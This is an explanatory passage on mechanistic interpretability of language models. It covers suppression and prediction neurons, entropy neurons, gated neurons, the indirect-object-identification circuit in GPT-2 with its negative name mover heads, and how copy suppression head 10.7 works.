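An analysis that looks only at the tokens a neuron raises the most can miss suppression. Geva and colleagues interpreted output vectors by having annotators look for a common theme in each vector's 30 highest-scoring tokens. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) also looked at the lowest-scoring tokens. They studied Meta's OPT models, which use ReLU and range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters.

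The first half of these models contains many token detectors, neurons that respond to between one and five particular tokens regardless of the earlier text. To count as a token detector, a neuron had to be active at least 95% of the time when one of its tokens occurred, and those tokens had to account for at least 95% of its activations. The largest model has 5,351 such neurons. For over 80% of the token detectors, the output vector points away from the tokens that trigger them. For example, a neuron in layer 5 that responds to "weather" promotes "patterns" and "conditions", which could follow, and suppresses "weather" itself.

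The suppressed token here is the model's current input, which may not be a plausible next token, but removing it can still affect the prediction. GPT-2 uses the same vectors to represent input tokens and to compute logits, so the residual stream at "weather" starts out containing u(weather). The dot product of that vector with itself is its squared length, which is always positive, so the starting vector favours predicting "weather" again. A neuron that writes in the opposite direction to u(weather) removes both this bias and the information about which token is the current one.

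The output weights alone don't show whether promotion or elimination matters more. They also show a neuron's effect on the logits only if later layers leave its output vector mostly unchanged. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers of the newer models they studied. This makes it more reasonable to interpret early neurons in terms of tokens.

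### Suppression neurons

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, examined the effect of each neuron on the whole vocabulary. They took the dot product of its output vector with every unembedding direction and studied the shape of the resulting distribution of about 50,000 numbers. Three types stood out:

- Prediction neurons raise the logits of a small set of related tokens and leave most others nearly unchanged. One raises the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are usually years.
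- Suppression neurons lower the logits of such a set. One lowers every token that contains an opening parenthesis.
- Partition neurons divide the vocabulary in two, raising one part and lowering the other. One raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers those that don't.

Two statistics identify these types automatically. If x is the effect on a token, μ the average effect and σ the standard deviation, then

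skew = average of ((x − μ)/σ)³

kurtosis = average of ((x − μ)/σ)⁴

Kurtosis is high when a few tokens have much larger effects than the rest, and skew shows whether these outliers lie above or below the average. A normal distribution has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. Idealised neurons with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would give these values:

| Neuron | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Raises 100 tokens by 1 | +22 | 498 |
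| Lowers 100 tokens by 1 | −22 | 498 |
| Raises half of the tokens by 1 and lowers the other half by 1 | 0 | 1 |

Real neurons also have small effects on all the other tokens, which makes their values less extreme. Because the formulas subtract the average, "suppression" here means lowering a few tokens relative to the average token.

Gurnee and colleagues applied these measures to five copies of GPT-2 medium trained from different random starting weights. In all five, prediction neurons became more common after the halfway point through the network, until a sudden shift to suppression neurons at the very end. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern. GPT-2 uses the same vectors for input and output tokens, but Pythia uses separate ones, so sharing vectors doesn't explain the pattern.

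Suppression neurons activate far more often when the next token is one of those they suppress. For instance, a neuron that lowers the probability of years is most active just before a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that such neurons respond when a year is plausible but not certain, and that they work with prediction neurons to give a better-calibrated probability.

Gradient descent can produce such a neuron. Suppose a year follows 60% of the time in the texts where the neuron is active, while the rest of the model gives years a total probability of 0.75. The average push on their logits is 0.60 − 0.75 = −0.15. If the neuron lowers those logits by 0.69, the probability falls to 0.60, and the average loss on whether a year comes next drops from 0.73 to 0.67. The neuron increases the loss in the 60% of cases where a year follows, but reduces it by more in the other 40%.

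In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) trained simple classifiers on neuron activations to predict whether the next token would be the ending "-ing". The best single-neuron classifiers relied on suppression neurons and were about as accurate as the model itself, so the activation of a neuron that lowers the probability of "-ing" is a good sign that "-ing" is coming. Classifiers that combined several neurons did better still, as one would expect if many imperfect neurons jointly set the probability.

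They also counted both types in eleven models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Microsoft Phi families. Prediction neurons appear around the middle of the model, are most common at about 85% of its depth and then decline. Suppression neurons are most common in the final layers, where they outnumber prediction neurons. In the Phi models, prediction neurons make up nearly 15% of some layers and suppression neurons up to 25%, five to eight times the density in GPT-2.

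Lad and colleagues call the last phase of processing "residual sharpening" and suggest that suppression neurons delete obsolete features, make invalid tokens less likely or adjust confidence. The logit lens shows that predictions keep approaching their final form after the number of prediction neurons has started to fall, sometimes faster than before. That fits a role for suppression but doesn't establish one, because Lad and colleagues deleted and swapped whole layers, which also affected prediction neurons and attention heads.

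### Why these results are compatible

Gurnee and colleagues found that late MLP layers build predictions by both promoting and suppressing tokens, and they present this as a refinement of the 2022 conclusion. The two studies agree more than it appears from their conclusions, because Geva and colleagues also saw strong negative scores in the final layers. Geva and colleagues' saturation events exclude the last layer.

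The choice of tokens matters as much as the choice of layers. Geva and colleagues scored one token per event, so a neuron that suppresses years could show up as a suppressor only when the scored token was a year. The 30 highest-scoring tokens of a neuron that suppresses parentheses may have nothing in common, because the parentheses are at the bottom of the list. In GPT-2, annotators could assign only 37% of the top tokens to any concept, and some of the remaining 63% may belong to neurons that mainly suppress tokens.

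The studies also weight neurons differently. Geva and colleagues selected the strongest contributions to each text, while a count based on output weights treats rarely active and constantly active neurons equally. Most neurons in a layer could therefore be suppression neurons even if the layer's largest effects on a given text are promotions.

None of these measures captures indirect suppression. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that can switch off an attention head by making it attend to the beginning-of-text token. In GPT-2 medium, a typical head writes a vector about 19 times shorter for this token than for others, so a head that attends only to it adds almost nothing. If the head would otherwise have copied "John", the neuron lowers the logit of "John" without writing against the unembedding direction of "John".

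### Neurons that can do both

GPT-2 and OPT neurons have activations that are positive or close to zero, so the output vector shows which tokens a neuron raises and which it lowers. Most recent open models, including Llama and OLMo, use gated neurons instead. Each one has two input vectors, and its activation is a product:

activation = Swish(g) × a

Here g is the dot product of the residual stream (after normalisation) with the gate vector, and a is its dot product with the other input vector. Swish(g) = g / (1 + exp(−g)) is close to g for large positive values and never falls below about −0.28. The signs of g and a give four cases:

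| g | a | Activation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Positive, can be large | Adds the output vector |
| Positive | Negative | Negative, can be large | Subtracts the output vector |
| Negative | Positive | Negative, usually small | Subtracts a little of it |
| Negative | Negative | Positive, usually small | Adds a little of it |

*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes a neuron in OLMo-7B that can either promote or suppress the token "when". If the residual stream points towards time-related words but not yet towards "when", the neuron's activation is negative and it promotes "when". If the residual stream points towards neither, the activation is positive and the neuron suppresses "when" further. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), which presents a tool for studying gated neurons,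 treats the four sign combinations separately because their functions can differ considerably.

Skew therefore can't separate prediction neurons from suppression neurons in a gated model. Reversing both the output vector and the input vector that gives *a* doesn't change the neuron's behaviour, as Gerstner and Schütze point out, but it does reverse the sign of the skew. Training normally starts from random weights that make both versions equally likely, so we should expect equal numbers of positive and negative skews whatever the layer does. This problem doesn't affect the counts for GPT-2, Pythia and Phi, because their neurons are ungated.

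A neuron that promotes a token can look from its output vector as if it suppresses that token. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password cracker John the Ripper. Its output vector points away from "John", but its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it always adds the reverse of that vector.

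Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have most of their influence when their activation is in its top 3% or bottom 3%, so negative activations matter as well as positive ones. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in each forward pass raised the loss by only 2.9%. This supports Geva and colleagues' decision to focus on strong activations, although their ten neurons per layer were only 0.24% of the total.

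Gerstner and Schütze compared the direction a neuron reads with the direction it writes, a measure that doesn't depend on the arbitrary sign. An enrichment neuron adds more of what it reads, and a depletion neuron writes the opposite. In all twelve gated models they tested, the typical neuron leans towards enrichment in the early-middle layers and towards depletion in the last ones. This resembles the late shift to suppression in ungated models, but depletion doesn't always lower a token's logit. If the residual stream points away from "again", removing that direction raises the logit of "again".

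One depletion neuron in OLMo-7B both suppresses and promotes "again". It often suppresses the word where the next token is "meanwhile" or "instead", perhaps to keep the model from predicting "again" in place of these similar words. After "once", where "again" is plausible, the neuron's activation is weakly negative, which promotes the word. Gerstner and Schütze chose their examples because they were easy to interpret and classified neurons by their weights, so they don't yet know how much depletion neurons contribute to predictions.

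### Looped models and layers that correct each other

Looped models pass the residual stream through the same block of layers several times, so they can help show whether suppression neurons belong at a certain depth or near the output. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo et al., 2026) locates prediction and suppression neurons in several looped models. In most, these neurons are concentrated in the final layers, which come after the loop and run only once. Ouro has no such layers, and its prediction and suppression neurons are inside the loop.

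Ouro's intermediate predictions fit this arrangement. In the later passes, the logit lens's accuracy falls in the early layers and recovers towards the end, so the model seems to turn its representation into next-token predictions and back again on each pass. Both types of neuron thus appear where the model produces token predictions, however many passes it has already made. Some of these models have gated neurons, whose location is more informative than the split between the two types.

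*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that adjacent layers systematically counteract each other's additions to the residual stream in five of seven major families of open models. The effect occurs on nearly all tokens, is strongest on punctuation and numbers, and develops during pretraining. Its strength also depends on what the previous layer added.

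Patrawala and colleagues propose a "propose-and-reject" hypothesis, in which a layer adds several candidate features and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones. This would suppress features, which may or may not correspond to tokens. Suppose one layer adds (3, 1) to a two-number stream and the next adds (−2, 1). The total is (1, 2), so the second layer has cancelled most of the first number and doubled the second. If the logits of "Mary" and "John" depend only on the second number, the cancellation suppresses neither name. Patrawala and colleagues found that the correction is confined to a small subspace while the layer promotes other subspaces.

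### Lowering a token or lowering confidence

A neuron can also reduce the probability of the leading token without targeting that token specifically. Gurnee and colleagues found such a neuron in the last layer of a GPT-2 medium model. Its weights are unusually large, but its direct effects vary less across the logits than those of any other neuron in the model. They call it an entropy neuron, after the standard measure of how widely a prediction spreads its probability.

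The neuron works through the normalisation step before the unembedding, which divides the residual stream by its standard deviation. It adds a long vector that is almost perpendicular to the unembedding directions. This barely changes the dot products with those directions but increases the standard deviation, so all the logits shrink together. If the added vector is perpendicular to the stream and 1.73 times as long, the standard deviation doubles and every logit halves.

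In the three-token example, where "Mary" is right and the model favours "John", this has a very different effect from suppressing "John":

| Change | Mary | John | Other | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.04 | 1.35 |
| Lower John by 2 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Halve all logits | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 1.10 |

Halving the logits lowers the probability of "John", but "John" still leads. This helps here because the model was confident and wrong. If "Mary" had been ahead with logits of 4, 3 and 0, halving them would have increased the loss from 0.33 to 0.55.

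To test the mechanism, Gurnee and colleagues fixed the entropy neuron's activation at increasing values and compared the effects with those of 20 random neurons from the last two layers. The normalisation scale and the entropy rose sharply, while the rank of the correct token hardly changed. In the previous layer, they found a neuron that writes in nearly the opposite direction and makes the prediction more confident. In some cases, a higher activation of the entropy neuron lowered the entropy, so the account is incomplete.

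In some Pythia models, the entropy of the logit-lens prediction rises just before the output. Lad and colleagues suggest that suppression neurons in the last layers tone down overconfident predictions, but entropy neurons could cause the same rise. Comparing the differences between logits can distinguish the two explanations. An entropy neuron shrinks all the differences by the same factor, while direct suppression of "John" changes only those that involve "John".

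## Why does the circuit for picking the right name contain heads that oppose it?

Two of the attention heads with the largest direct effect on GPT-2 small's choice between "Mary" and "John" push it towards "John", the wrong name. Wang and colleagues discovered them in 2022 and guessed that they protect the model from overconfident mistakes. McDougall and colleagues later explained them as copy suppression heads, which lower the logit of a token that the model is about to repeat. The same circuit also contains heads that suppress "John", and it can hardly do the task without them.

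### The circuit step by step

Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the logits with path patching, a form of activation patching that isolates one route through the model. To measure a head's direct effect on the logits, they replaced its output with its output on a sentence about three unrelated people, while holding all other heads at their usual values. They then looked for the heads that influence the ones they had just found, and so on back to the input. The resulting circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", they work as follows (head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero):

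1. At "went", two previous token heads (2.2 and 4.11) record that the token just before was "John".
2. At the second "John", three duplicate token heads (0.1, 0.10 and 3.0) attend to the first "John". Four induction heads (5.5, 5.8, 5.9 and 6.9) use the record from step 1 and attend to "went", two of them only weakly. Both groups signal that "John" is a repeat and where it first occurred.
3. At the final "to", four S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, with S for "subject") attend to the second "John" and pass this signal on. It makes later heads attend less to "John".
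4. Also at "to", three name mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its logit.
5. Two negative name mover heads (10.7 and 11.10) lower the logit of the name they attend to, which is again mostly "Mary".

The other eight are backup name movers, which matter mainly when an experimenter ablates the regular ones.

In this circuit, the S-inhibition heads use the induction heads' output as a pointer to the first "John". This is an unusual role for induction heads, because one that attends to "went" would normally promote "went" as the next token.

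To find out what the S-inhibition heads write, Wang and colleagues replaced their output with output from altered sentences. Some alterations swapped the positions of the two names, and others changed which name was the repeated one. The results fit a simple formula with an average error of 7% of the normal logit difference:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 P + 0.99 T

The signal carries both the name "John" and the position where it first appears. Changing only the name to "Mary" reduced the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" from 3.55 to 1.77. Changing only the position to that of "Mary" reduced it to −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". Position therefore matters more than the name. The position information seems to be relative, since a longer opening before the names made no difference.

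### Copying and its reverse

Wang and colleagues found that the name movers' attention to "Mary" averaged 0.59. The more a head attended to a name, the more it wrote along that name's unembedding direction, with a correlation above 0.81.

In a second test, Wang and colleagues examined the heads' weights. They took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP layer, applied a head's output-value (OV) matrix as if the head attended only to that name, and converted the result to logits. The head's copy score is the share of cases in which the name was among the top five tokens. All three name movers scored above 95%, while the average head scored below 20%.

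The negative name movers pass the same tests with the sign reversed. When Wang and colleagues multiplied these heads' OV matrices by −1, the copy score was 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) used a different method, also based only on the weights, and likewise classified all three name movers as copying names and both negative name movers as suppressing them.

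The circuit thus contains both kinds of suppression. The S-inhibition heads indirectly suppress the wrong name, which helps, while the negative name movers directly suppress the right one, which hurts. Wang and colleagues also ran the circuit on its own, with all other heads replaced by their averages, and removed heads from it:

| Heads removed from the circuit | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| All four S-inhibition heads | 0.24 |
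| Negative head 11.10 | 3.13 |
| Negative head 10.7 | 3.27 |
| Both negative heads | 4.07 |

The circuit barely distinguishes the two names without its S-inhibition heads, but removing the negative heads makes it separate them better than the full model, which has a logit difference of 3.56.

### The hedging guess

Training changes weights to reduce the loss, so it is strange that training produced two heads that undo part of what three others do. Wang and colleagues speculated that these negative heads "hedge" by making predictions less confident, which lowers the loss when the model is wrong.

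Simple arithmetic makes the hedging explanation plausible. Suppose the copying heads give a name a probability of 0.99 and the negative heads reduce it to 0.90. If the name does come next, the loss rises by 0.10. If another token comes next, the loss falls by 2.30, because every other token is now ten times as probable. Hedging therefore lowers the average loss if the name fails to appear more than about 4% of the time.

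Opposing the right name can't help on the IOI sentences themselves, where the right answer is always the name that occurs once. The negative heads must therefore be useful on other text, and they are active well beyond this task. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-2 small a sequence of random tokens followed by an exact repeat, and the negative heads again lowered the logit of the token that came next. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* likewise found that all five heads implement many relations besides copying or suppressing names.

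The guess that the negative heads hedge doesn't explain why the model needs separate heads for hedging, when the name movers could simply copy less. It also leaves out what the negative heads might detect that the name movers miss.

### A negative head that helps

The larger GPT-2 medium has a negative head that improves its performance on IOI. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found most of the same circuit in this model, including one active negative head, 19.1. Head 19.1 attends only to the second "John" and lowers the logit of "John". In their path patching, it contributed more to the logit difference than any other head.

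Whether a negative head opposes the right answer therefore depends on where it attends. Merullo and colleagues showed this with a second task, Colored Objects. The prompt lists three objects with their colours, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one. GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colours but was right only 49.6% of the time.

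On this task, the three S-inhibition heads spread their attention over all the colours, so they gave no useful signal. Head 19.1 attended mostly to the very first token, which usually means that a head is inactive. Merullo and colleagues forced these four heads to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours:

| Heads forced to attend to the wrong colours | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
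| Negative head only | 78.1% |
| S-inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

Direct and indirect suppression worked about equally well alone, and better together. Forcing all four heads caused no new mistakes. As in IOI, the S-inhibition heads worked by making the copying heads attend less to the wrong colours. However, the experimenters had to specify which colours were wrong. GPT-2 medium can therefore use suppression when the heads are directed at the wrong colours, but it often fails to direct them there itself.

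The unmodified model relies on a positive signal instead. Three "content gatherer" heads identify which object the question is about and direct the copying heads towards its colour. When Merullo and colleagues blocked these heads' access to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about chance. About 78% of the most important heads were the same in the two tasks, so much of the circuit for copying an item from a list works with either kind of signal.

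### Does the task require suppression?

GPT-2's circuit might be complicated because the model also has to do many other things. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, therefore trained very small transformers only on a symbolic version of IOI. Each sequence has a start marker, two different names drawn from a set of six, a repeat of one of them, and a marker after which the model must give the name that wasn't repeated. For example, "Mary John John" should lead to "Mary". The models have no MLP blocks or normalisation.

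A model with one layer and one head gave each of the two names a probability of about 0.5. With two heads in the same layer and the same number of parameters, it solved the task perfectly. The first head attends to the first two names and raises both. Its output lies closest to the direction Mary + John, so Adhikari calls it additive. The output of the second, contrastive head lies closest to Mary − John. If these were the exact outputs, the sum would be

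(Mary + John) + (Mary − John) = 2 Mary

and "John" would cancel out. The measured outputs are less clean, as the second head also writes partly along Mary + John.

A short derivation shows why one of the heads has to suppress. Assume that a head treats all names alike, so that its attention to the three names depends only on their positions. Call these attention weights a, b and s, where s is for the last name. The head changes a name's logit by c times its total attention to that name, so it copies if c is positive and suppresses if c is negative. The margins of the right name over the wrong one, summed over all heads, are then

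"Mary John John": Σ c (a − b − s)

"Mary John Mary": Σ c (b − a − s)

Both must be positive, so their sum, −2 Σ c s, must be positive too. This requires at least one head that attends to the last name to have a negative c, so copying heads alone would not be enough, however many there were.

A suppressing head alone would not be enough either, because it could push "John" below "Mary" but could not raise "Mary" above the four names that don't occur in the sequence. The simplest solution is one head that copies the first two names and another that subtracts the last one. If the first head adds 4 to the logits of both names and the second subtracts 4 from that of "John", "Mary" has a logit of 4 and the other five names have 0, which gives "Mary" a probability of 0.92.

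Adhikari's second head works partly like this. When Adhikari gave all names the same averaged embedding, the head attended mainly to the final name. With normal embeddings, it also attended to the unrepeated name in the first clause. It can't have identified that name by comparing it with the others, because a one-layer model computes each attention score from a single token and its position. The pattern must depend on differences between individual names, which the derivation leaves out.

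With a second layer, attention can depend on whether a name is a repeat, so the derivation no longer applies and copying heads can attend to the right name. Adhikari (2026) reports, in the version for a workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics, that a model with two layers of one head each performs about as well as the two-head model. Removing the first layer's output from the second head's queries reduced the model's accuracy by about 100%. GPT-2's S-inhibition heads also work by changing the queries of later heads. Direct suppression is therefore necessary only in a very shallow model, because deeper ones can steer attention instead.

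The small models leave out a great deal of what makes the task hard in real text:

- The wrong name is always the last name before the answer. A model can subtract whatever is in that position without detecting any repetition, which wouldn't work in sentences with a different structure.
- Every training batch contained all 60 possible sequences, so perfect accuracy doesn't show that the model could handle a new combination of names.
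- The right answer is always certain. A model has no reason to hedge here, and the contrastive head helps the right name. It is therefore a poor model of GPT-2 small's negative name movers, although it resembles head 19.1 in GPT-2 medium.
- Adhikari examined only fully trained models, so it is unknown when the two heads took on their different roles.

### How far the original circuit generalises

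The algorithm that Wang and colleagues proposed removes every name that occurs more than once, so it should fail if "Mary" is also repeated. They tested this by adding sentences such as "Mary had a good day." The mean logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time instead of 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors. Even with "Mary" repeated, the model still does much better than the algorithm would.

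Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared the whole model with the original circuit on such prompts, again measuring logit differences:

| Prompt | Whole model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| "Mary" occurs twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
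| "Mary" occurs three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit outperforms the full model only because of how it is tested. The test runs the circuit alone and replaces everything outside it with averages. In the original circuit, only the second "John" is connected to the duplicate token heads, so the averaging removes the information that "Mary" is repeated too. As a result, the S-inhibition heads always suppress "John".

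When Nainani and colleagues searched for circuits on the new prompts, they found all 26 original heads again, plus 10 extra connections for each additional "Mary". These connections carry the signal that "Mary" is repeated, so some of the inhibition applies to the right answer. In the full model, for example, S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the repeated "John" and the repeated "Mary". Other S-inhibition heads still attend much more to "John", which helps explain why the model usually gets the answer right.

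A model can reuse the same heads but connect them differently. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) built seven variants of IOI and used an automatic method to find a circuit for each. They then tested whether a circuit found on one variant also explained the model's behaviour on a similar one. In GPT-2 small, none of the seven pairs worked in both directions, six worked in one direction, and one worked in neither. Two newer models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, did only slightly better, with three of 14 pairs working in both directions.

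GPT-2 small's accuracy also varied by sentence type, from about 99% on standard sentences and 95% on passive ones to 68% when an added clause repeated the right name and 61% with three people. Llama-3.1-8B got all of them right, so these failures are limitations of a small model from 2019.

Even the order of the two names changes how GPT-2 small finds the answer. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt, including the signals that determine where each head attends. The circuits fell into two clear groups, depending on which name came first. Name mover 9.9 appears in both groups, but the signals it receives in one point partly opposite to those it receives in the other.

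When the right name comes second, as in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a feature that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". S-inhibition head 8.6 writes the same feature at the final "to", and the match makes head 9.9 attend to "Kelly". Franco and colleagues describe this as suppressing "Jack", but it could equally be called selecting "Kelly". When the right name comes first, this feature doesn't help, and head 9.9 relies on more general signals about parallel structure. In Pythia-160M, however, the circuits grouped mainly by the wording of the sentence rather than by name order.

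## How does a copy suppression head work?

A copy suppression head attends to an earlier occurrence of a token that the model is about to predict and lowers that token's logit. The best-studied example is head 10.7 in GPT-2 small (often written L10H7), one of the two negative heads that oppose "Mary" in the indirect object task. McDougall and colleagues examined its weights and its behaviour on ordinary web text, and found that copy suppression accounts for most of its effect on predictions. This lowers the model's loss on average, although it raises the loss when the copied token is correct. Researchers still don't fully understand how the head detects which token the model is about to predict.

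### The rule in three steps

Take the text "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war":

1. Earlier layers predict "love", copying it from the text.
2. At "and", head 10.7 attends back to "love".
3. The head writes against the unembedding direction of "love", which lowers its logit and leaves more probability for "war".

McDougall, Conmy and Rushing (2023) report in their blog post *All's Fair in Love and Love* that without the copy suppression head, GPT-2 small continues with "love and love".

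As an invented example, suppose the earlier layers give "love" a probability of 0.50, "war" 0.30 and everything else 0.20, and the head lowers the logit of "love" by 1.5. The probabilities become 0.18, 0.49 and 0.33, and the loss on "war" falls from 1.20 to 0.71. If the text had continued with "love" instead, the loss would have risen from 0.69 to 1.70.

The same thing happens in web text. After "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", the earlier layers predict "Adobe" again, and the head lowers its probability in favour of "passwords". After "successfully stopped cocaine and", the head lowers the probability of "cocaine", and the correct next word is "alcohol".

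To find out how typical such cases are, McDougall and colleagues looked at the 5% of predictions where the head helps most, which account for half of its total benefit. They counted a case as copy suppression if it met three conditions:

- One of the model's ten leading predictions just before the head was a token that had already occurred in the text.
- That token was one of the two that the head attended to most.
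- It was also among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

In their sample, 80% of the cases met all three conditions. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) gives a stricter rule, in which the head lowers a token's logit only if the token occurs in the text and the model is confidently predicting it. The other 20% of the sample suggest that this rule may have exceptions.

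### Reading the rule from the weights

Whether the head attends to "love" depends on its query-key (QK) matrix, and what it then writes depends on its output-value (OV) matrix. Both matrices are fixed after training, so researchers can test them on every token in the vocabulary without running any text. For each pair of tokens i and j, McDougall and colleagues computed

OV(i, j) = u(i) · W_OV e(j)

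QK(i, j) = u(i) · W_QK e(j)

where u(i) is the unembedding direction of token i and e(j) is the vector that represents token j after the first MLP layer. OV(i, j) is the change in the logit of i when the head gives all its attention to j. QK(i, j) is the attention score that j would get if the residual stream contained nothing but a prediction of i. (Both ignore normalisation.) Copy suppression requires OV(love, love) to be very negative and QK(love, love) to be large.

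They used the vector after the first MLP layer because later parts of GPT-2 small seem to identify tokens more by that layer's output than by the original embedding. When they deleted the original embedding from the residual stream just after this layer, the loss fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044.

For each token j, the OV test ranks all 50,257 tokens by how much attending to j would lower their logits. For 84.70% of tokens, j itself is among the ten most suppressed, and for 98.86% it is among the most suppressed 5%. With a random matrix, these shares would be about 0.02% and 5%. The tokens that the head suppresses least are mostly function words such as "of", "the", "this" and "their".

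The result largely holds for real text. McDougall and colleagues collected cases from web text where the head gave at least 10% of its attention to one token. In 78.24% of them, that token was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most.

The QK test identifies which earlier token would attract the most attention if the model were predicting token i. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, that token was i itself. But GPT-2 uses the same vectors for input tokens and predictions, so the head might only be matching similar vectors. In that case, it would attend to earlier copies of the current token instead of the predicted one.

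To check, McDougall and colleagues replaced the prediction u(i) with the vectors that represent i as an input token. The matching token's median rank dropped from 1st to between 64th and 79th, depending on the vectors used. For duplicate token head 3.0, which marks the second "John" as a repeat, the matching token's median rank was 2nd with input tokens and around 1,900th with predictions. Head 10.7 therefore attends to copies of the predicted token, while head 3.0 attends to copies of the current one.

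The QK test can also find negative heads without using any prompts from the indirect object task. In the first version of their paper, McDougall and colleagues ran the test on every head in GPT-2 medium. The two heads that stood out most were among that model's three most negative heads on the indirect object task.

### Near-identical tokens

Head 10.7 often suppresses a variant of the attended token more strongly than the token itself. In 42% of the web-text cases, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but not the most suppressed. In 90% of those, the most suppressed token differed from it only in capitalisation, a leading space, a grammatical ending or the way the word splits into tokens. In one text, for example, the head attends to "prisons" and most strongly suppresses "prison". In another, it attends to "keley", a fragment of "Berkeley", and suppresses the token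 for the whole name.

Variants of a word have similar unembedding directions, so suppressing one also suppresses the others, but this similarity explains only part of the effect. The average cosine similarity between the attended token and the most suppressed one was only 0.52. If the head wrote exactly the negative of the "prisons" direction, and the "prison" direction had the same length and this cosine similarity to it, "prison" would fall only about half as far as "prisons". It falls further, so the OV matrix must contain something more specific than a reversed copy of each token. McDougall and colleagues suggest calling this "semantic copy suppression".

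This is useful because the model's wrong guess is often a variant of an earlier word. In the prison example, only the plural has appeared in the text, but the earlier layers predict the singular, which fits the grammar.

### Deleting everything except copy suppression

The weight tests use one token at a time, whereas a real residual stream contains much more. McDougall and colleagues therefore ran the model on web text with a version of head 10.7 that could do nothing but suppress copies. They made two changes to its output:

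- **Attention.** They kept what the head wrote from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model, by the logit lens, most strongly predicted at that point. They replaced its output from all other tokens with averages.
- **Writing.** From what was left, they kept only the part that lowers the attended token's own logit.

In "All's fair in love and", this keeps the part of the head's output that lowers the prediction of "love" because the head attends to "love". It removes anything the head carries over from "fair". It also removes any effect of "love" on other words, except effects that come from the overlap between their unembedding directions and that of "love".

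They measured how far this changed the model's predictions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π is the normal set of probabilities and π′ the altered one, then

KL = Σᵢ πᵢ log(πᵢ / π′ᵢ)

This is zero if the predictions are the same and grows as they move apart. The comparison is with a full ablation, which replaces the head's entire direct effect on the logits with an average:

effect explained = 1 − KL(copy suppression only) / KL(full ablation)

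A score of 100% would mean that the model predicts exactly as before, and 0% would mean that keeping copy suppression is no better than keeping nothing.

| What remains of head 10.7 | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| Attention to strongly predicted tokens, writing unrestricted | 95.2% |
| Lowering of the attended token, attention unrestricted | 81.1% |
| Both restrictions (copy suppression only) | 76.9% |

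Where the head matters most, copy suppression explains more. In the 1% of predictions that a full ablation changes most, the score was 88.1%.

The 76.9% is based on KL divergence, which grows roughly with the square of a small change in the logits, so moderate errors have little effect on the score. In the invented "love" example, a head that lowered the logit by 0.75 instead of 1.5 would score 78%. The figure doesn't mean that the rule covers 76.9% of the head's output or of the cases in which it acts.

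Other measures give different figures. Copy suppression preserved 82% of the head's average benefit to the loss. But when McDougall and colleagues added up the sizes of the changes in loss, so that increases and decreases didn't cancel, the score was only 45%. Part of the gap between this score and the one based on KL divergence must come from the squaring, since changes in loss are closer to proportional. In the "love" example, the half-strength head would score 62% on this measure instead of 78%. KL divergence also gives little weight to improbable tokens. If the head raises the right token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.0002, the loss falls by 0.69, but the KL divergence hardly changes.

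Head 10.7 scored highest in the last three layers on ablations of this kind, but many other heads there also scored above 50%. One likely reason is that the attention filter is loose, letting through 50 tokens in a text of 1,000. The evidence for copy suppression is therefore strongest when the ablation, the weight tests and the examples from real text are taken together.

### How does the head recognise a prediction?

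The attention filter deletes some of head 10.7's attention and leaves the rest unchanged, so the 95.2% result doesn't show what determines where the head attends.

In a stricter test, McDougall and colleagues recalculated the attention score for each earlier token using only the part of the current residual stream that lies along that token's unembedding direction. If the head recognises predictions by their unembedding directions, this should hardly matter. Instead, the share of the head's effect that this explained fell to 25%, even though they didn't restrict what the head wrote.

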